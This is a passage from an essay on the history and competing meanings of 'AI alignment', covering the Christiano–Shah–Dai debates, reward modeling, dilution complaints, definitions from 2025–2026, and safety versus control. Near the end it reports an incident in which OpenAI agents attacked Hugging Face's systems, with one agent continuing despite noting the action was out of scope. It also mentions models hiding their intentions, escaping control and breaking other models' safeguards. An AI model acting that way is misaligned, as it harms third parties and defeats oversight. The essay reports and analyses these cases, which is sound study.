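Another commenter had classified every item on the list as an alignment failure. He thought that an AI trying to do the right thing would make this kind of mistake by default, so to be safe it had to know when to consult people first. Christiano thought that knowing when to consult people was mostly easy, because an AI needs little wisdom to notice that a permanent, binding agreement is a serious step, even if it would need enormous sophistication to tell which agreements are good. Dai was less confident, because an AI built by Christiano's methods might be very capable in some areas and much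 weaker in others.

### Disagreements about words and about danger

Some of this dispute is only about words. Two people could agree on every fact about the suffering simulations and still disagree about whether to call the AI misaligned. Shah came to suspect that he had been discussing how to get AIs to do what we want, while Dai had been discussing how to make the future go well.

There is still a good reason to distinguish motives from outcomes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that outcomes alone cannot reveal misalignment, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. It proposes judging a system against intentions or other targets fixed in advance, because it is easy to reconstruct a suitable intention afterwards. This is a strong objection to using the broad definition to test individual systems, but it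 does not show which problems researchers should work on.

Shah hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later, so it matters whether the two can be separated. Dai imagined a system that combines an imitation of a well-meaning human with a superintelligent oracle that answers its questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle starts to pursue something harmful. Shah first called this a failure of competence, but when Dai asked about the system as a whole, Shah said it had no single motivation. Christiano said the system was not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. Dai then wondered when an AI itself could be called aligned, if the answer depended on the situation.

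Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, raised a similar problem about an AI that infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Its assumptions about human behaviour could be so poor that it gets the goals entirely wrong. In such a case, she asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the person wants from pursuing something unrelated. Good motivation alone would offer little protection against mistakes this large.

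Shah and Dai also disagreed about how far people could be trusted to handle the remaining dangers. Shah thought that if an AI's operators agreed that they needed to resolve deep questions about their values, a well-motivated AI would help them do it. If they did not agree, he doubted that a technical fix would work, since they would have little reason to use an AI that overruled them. He saw the problem as mainly one of social coordination and was weakly optimistic. Dai replied that if people could coordinate so well, they could also delay AI until researchers had solved the motivation problem, which would make that problem less urgent too. Shah thought it was easier to agree in advance on how to use a future technology than to stop a process already under way, but he admitted that he had started with an intuition and looked for reasons afterwards.

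Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that rival concepts of alignment across machine learning often reflect different beliefs about where harm will come from. People who worry about incompetent AI may want models to make fewer false statements, to reduce misinformation. Those who worry about misdirected competence, or capable systems that pursue the wrong things, may object to the same improvement unless it comes with specific safeguards, because it could also make a hostile system more effective. Shah's case for the narrow definition depends mainly on the fear of misdirected competence. Dai's well-meaning AI that corrupts human values fits neither category neatly, because it is dangerous when its technical ability far exceeds its moral understanding.

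## How the term spread and what the labels cover now

"AI alignment" became a common name for the field between 2018 and 2020. Rohin Shah used it for a newsletter he started in April 2018, the month Christiano published his definition. The Alignment Forum adopted the word in its name in July. In November, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the "agent alignment problem". Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

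The DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) treated alignment as the problem of building learning agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Unlike games, most useful tasks don't come with a score, and users often have only an implicit idea of what success would look like. The paper proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to learn what the user wants. An agent then learns by trial and error to score well according to that model. This assumes that people can often judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it.

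Like Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working as systems improved and would not cost so much that developers had a reason to skip them. They considered one agent with one user, and set aside whose preferences an agent should follow. But they defined alignment by how the agent behaves, while Christiano defined it by what the AI is trying to do. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who wanted oranges is aligned by Christiano's definition and probably not by theirs.

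### How much came from MIRI

According to davidad, nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. He includes its use at OpenAI, where Leike later led the alignment team, at DeepMind, and among a group at Berkeley and scattered researchers in Europe. Part of his argument is that neither the little-cited 2002 paper nor Russell's inconsistent usage could have spread the term so far.

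The DeepMind paper gives this some support, since it lists several MIRI publications among the work it builds on. But it also lists work by Russell, Amodei and Christiano, and a citation does not show where someone picked up a word. Researchers could also have chosen "alignment" independently, since it was an ordinary word. In *Alignment* (2025), a post on the blog Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman gives rough counts from a Google search of research literature. They rise from 19,000 for 1970–1974 to 1.22 million for 2010–2014, much faster than the counts for the word "results", which he used as a check. These counts cover every kind of alignment, including wheel alignment, but they show that the word was already widespread when MIRI adopted it.

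Davidad's claim is more convincing about the word than about its meaning, because MIRI's broad concern with good outcomes had narrowed at DeepMind to a question about one agent and one user.

The 2016 post deserves little credit for spreading the term "AI alignment". Jha and colleagues date its first uses to around 2016, and cite a text by Christiano from that year alongside one by Yudkowsky and one from MIRI. But the post used "value alignment" for its narrowest problem, and Christiano changed his vocabulary only when Bensinger asked him to. The DeepMind paper cites work of his from 2017. His adoption of the term and his 2018 definition probably did more to spread it than the post's three-part scheme.

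### Language models

The word's meaning changed again when language models became useful. David Krueger, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, describes this in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, which he seems to have written in 2026. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only to predict the next piece of text. It did not reliably follow instructions, but people could get it to do many tasks by starting a pattern for it to continue. For example, given a list of fruits with their French names and one name missing, it would supply it.

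GPT-3 could already translate, but it didn't tend to do so on request. Further training made it act as though it wanted to follow instructions. Krueger says that technical problems many AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field almost overnight.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained in this way, used the word for a wide range of faults. Jha and colleagues quote it as saying that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and so "are not aligned with their users". Christiano would not count a false answer as a failure of alignment if the model gave it because it did not know the true one.

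If developers train a model to follow an instruction it already understands, Christiano would call that alignment. If they teach it to understand instructions better, he would call that an improvement in capability, though he acknowledged that some people would call it alignment too. In practice the same training can do both, which makes the distinction hard to apply.

### The complaint about dilution

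Some people who worry about human extinction think AI companies have weakened the meaning of "alignment". *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, which the writer plex published on 31 March 2026, argues that the term originally meant building minds that would remain safe if they became far more capable than humans. Companies now use it for something much easier, roughly that a model does what people ask in the situations the companies have tested. Plex thinks progress on the easier problem gives people a false sense of security about the harder one.

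Plex's explanation is mainly about incentives. Work on products suits the skills of machine-learning companies, gives quick experimental results and makes money. Theoretical work on superintelligence is harder for funders to judge, and some experiments might be too dangerous to run before the theory is sound. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an earlier and more sceptical essay in The Gradient, makes the related complaint that the work mostly solves the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

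Plex also proposes a test under which a model is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks another model's safeguards and enables dangerous research. One commenter objected that a well-meaning model might write such code for someone who claimed to be studying defences, especially if it had no access to the outside world and could not check the claim. Plex replied that the standard may seem unreasonable for current systems but would be necessary for a strong superintelligence. Another commenter thought that surveillance or restrictions on access could provide some of the protection instead.

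The complaint led to a half-joking substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", whose meaning is hard to dilute. Christiano was sympathetic to using it for the specific task of preventing an AI from deliberately killing everyone, but he denied that "alignment" had ever meant only this. Russell's value alignment, MIRI's 2014 definition and Bostrom's control problem were all broader. He thought the community had defined its terms badly from the start, so there had been no clear term to corrupt. The person he was answering conceded that the word had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that discussions on LessWrong had usually been about that risk.

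Christiano is right about the history. Plex credits Russell with coining the term, but Russell expected the problem to arise even with fairly unintelligent machines. The warning about false security doesn't depend on this history, because methods that work while people can check a model's answers may fail once people can't, regardless of what the methods are called.

### Alignment in 2025 and 2026

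Recent definitions put more weight on behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its planning committee included Russell. It defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. The document does not claim that its definitions are better than others and offers them only to avoid confusion.

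Jha and colleagues instead separate three concepts by asking what people want to align, and with what:

- **Task Reliability:** an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. The concern is with behaviour that developers can measure, and the standard is what they intended.
- **Social Judiciousness:** an AI system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. The standard comes from outside the system and its developers.
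- **Takeover Avoidance:** an AI system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The main concern is with the goals of future systems that could escape human control.

A video recommender that gets people to click, as its developers intended, but makes them addicted may succeed by the first definition and fail by the second. Similarly, training a model to write out its reasoning inoffensively would improve the behaviour developers can see, but it could also teach the model to hide its intentions, which matters for Takeover Avoidance.

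None of the three definitions exactly matches Christiano's intent alignment. An AI that sincerely helps a fraudster is trying to do what its operator wants, but it fails the third definition as written because it pursues undesirable effects. The first definition is very strict. Jha and colleagues count a system as misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so a chess program is slightly misaligned whenever it misses the best move.

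AI companies mostly use the word "alignment" when discussing unwanted actions by their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, concerns models that work on their own for long periods. The models' persistence helps them solve hard problems but also makes unwanted actions more likely. During limited internal use, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed, and it suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from these cases, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. Alignment is one of several safety measures here, close to its place in Christiano's 2016 scheme.

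According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published operational definitions in 2026 that count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. METR applied the term to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. That agent's behaviour is also a clear case of misalignment by Christiano's definition, because it apparently understood what people wanted and did something else.

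*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a personal opinion essay, describes the goal as "robust reasonable compliance" and rejects the idea that alignment is about loving humanity. Conference organisers, by contrast, have broadened the term. The call for papers for the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reproduced in Liberman's post, announces a special track on AI alignment whose topics include control, security, governance and public participation. Christiano's 2016 scheme instead treated value alignment as part of control.

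### Safety and control

The meaning of "AI safety" has also widened and narrowed. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger says that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. He thinks they were trying to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that some self-described AI safety researchers did not work on existential risk. Others then promoted "AI existential safety" to restore the distinction.

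In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk. Five years later, a researcher described his own work to Krueger as "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger says that people now often use "safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, although it still covers other harms. He adds that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have associated the word with "wokeness", which led some organisations to say "AI security" instead.

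Engineers outside AI have a different objection to how people relate the two terms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that value alignment is a system requirement, meaning a statement of what a system should do to satisfy somebody's needs. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it meets its specification exactly. For example, a self-driving car may have a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn, and a related safety requirement not to cross into another lane if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or turn too sharply.

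Khlaaf concludes that alignment is not enough for safety and should not count as part of it. The first conclusion is persuasive, because even a well-intentioned specification can have harmful consequences that nobody foresaw. It also applies to companies that present a model's obedience as evidence of its safety. The second is less convincing as an objection to Christiano, who placed value alignment inside safety because it addresses one source of risk. It can do that without being sufficient for safety.

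"AI control" now usually means keeping an AI from causing serious harm even if its aims are bad, for instance by monitoring it and restricting what it can do.

### The gap between safety and ethics research

Research on AI ethics, which covers topics such as fairness and accountability, also uses the word "alignment". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat safety and ethics as two branches of work on alignment and measure how often researchers in the two collaborate. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then judged relevant. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

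Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking people who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. The figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and not from the division between safety and ethics.

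The study also leaves out journals, industry reports and preprints (papers released before peer review), and about half of the authors in the network had matched terms from both lists. It measures co-authorship, so it can't show whether the two groups read each other's work. Jha and colleagues cite it as evidence about citations, which it did not examine. Their claim that separate communities need not have conflicting aims is better supported.

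### Whether to keep the word

Several writers would drop "alignment" as the field's name. In *Don't Call It AI Alignment*, Gil argues that people disagree too much about ethics for "human values" to be a usable target, and that a general-purpose system has no single intended task. Gil would call the field "AI safety" and the technical problem "AI control", though "AI control" would now cause its own confusion.

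*AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes "Aimability" for the technical problem of directing an AI at a goal and "Goalcraft" for choosing the goal. Its author ran Twitter polls in which people split fairly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to the suggestion that anyone could finish the work of alignment, and suggests the name "Successfully Navigating AI Co-evolution" instead.

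Krueger's more practical worry is that the word's ambiguity consistently makes things look better than they are. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model seems so to its staff. Verifying that a model is aligned is a separate problem, which he calls the assurance problem and thinks may be much harder. People may also hear that a tool follows instructions and conclude that an independent agent could safely be given power. Even solving the technical problem would not settle whose intentions the AI served.

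The argument for keeping the word "alignment" is that any replacement would probably be diluted too. One commenter on *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* called the move away from "Friendly AI" a mistake. Another replied that people would have confused "friendly" with its everyday meaning or deliberately watered it down. "Safety" has already been diluted in a similar way, and it can also suggest that an AI too weak to be useful would count as a success. Bensinger still considers "AI alignment" a good name for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, and accepts "AGI existential safety" for the larger goal.

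One compromise is to keep the word "alignment" and qualify it. In *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (2024), Grietzer and Jha complained that researchers hide their basic assumptions about AI behind the term. One reply recommended more specific phrases because nobody had offered a better word. Jha and colleagues now similarly advise researchers to state what they are aligning and with what. This seems easier than renaming the field, since not everyone has to change at once.

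However, qualifications are easily lost outside research. Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the concepts. An official worried about AI systems copying themselves without permission could therefore order an audit for demographic bias instead.
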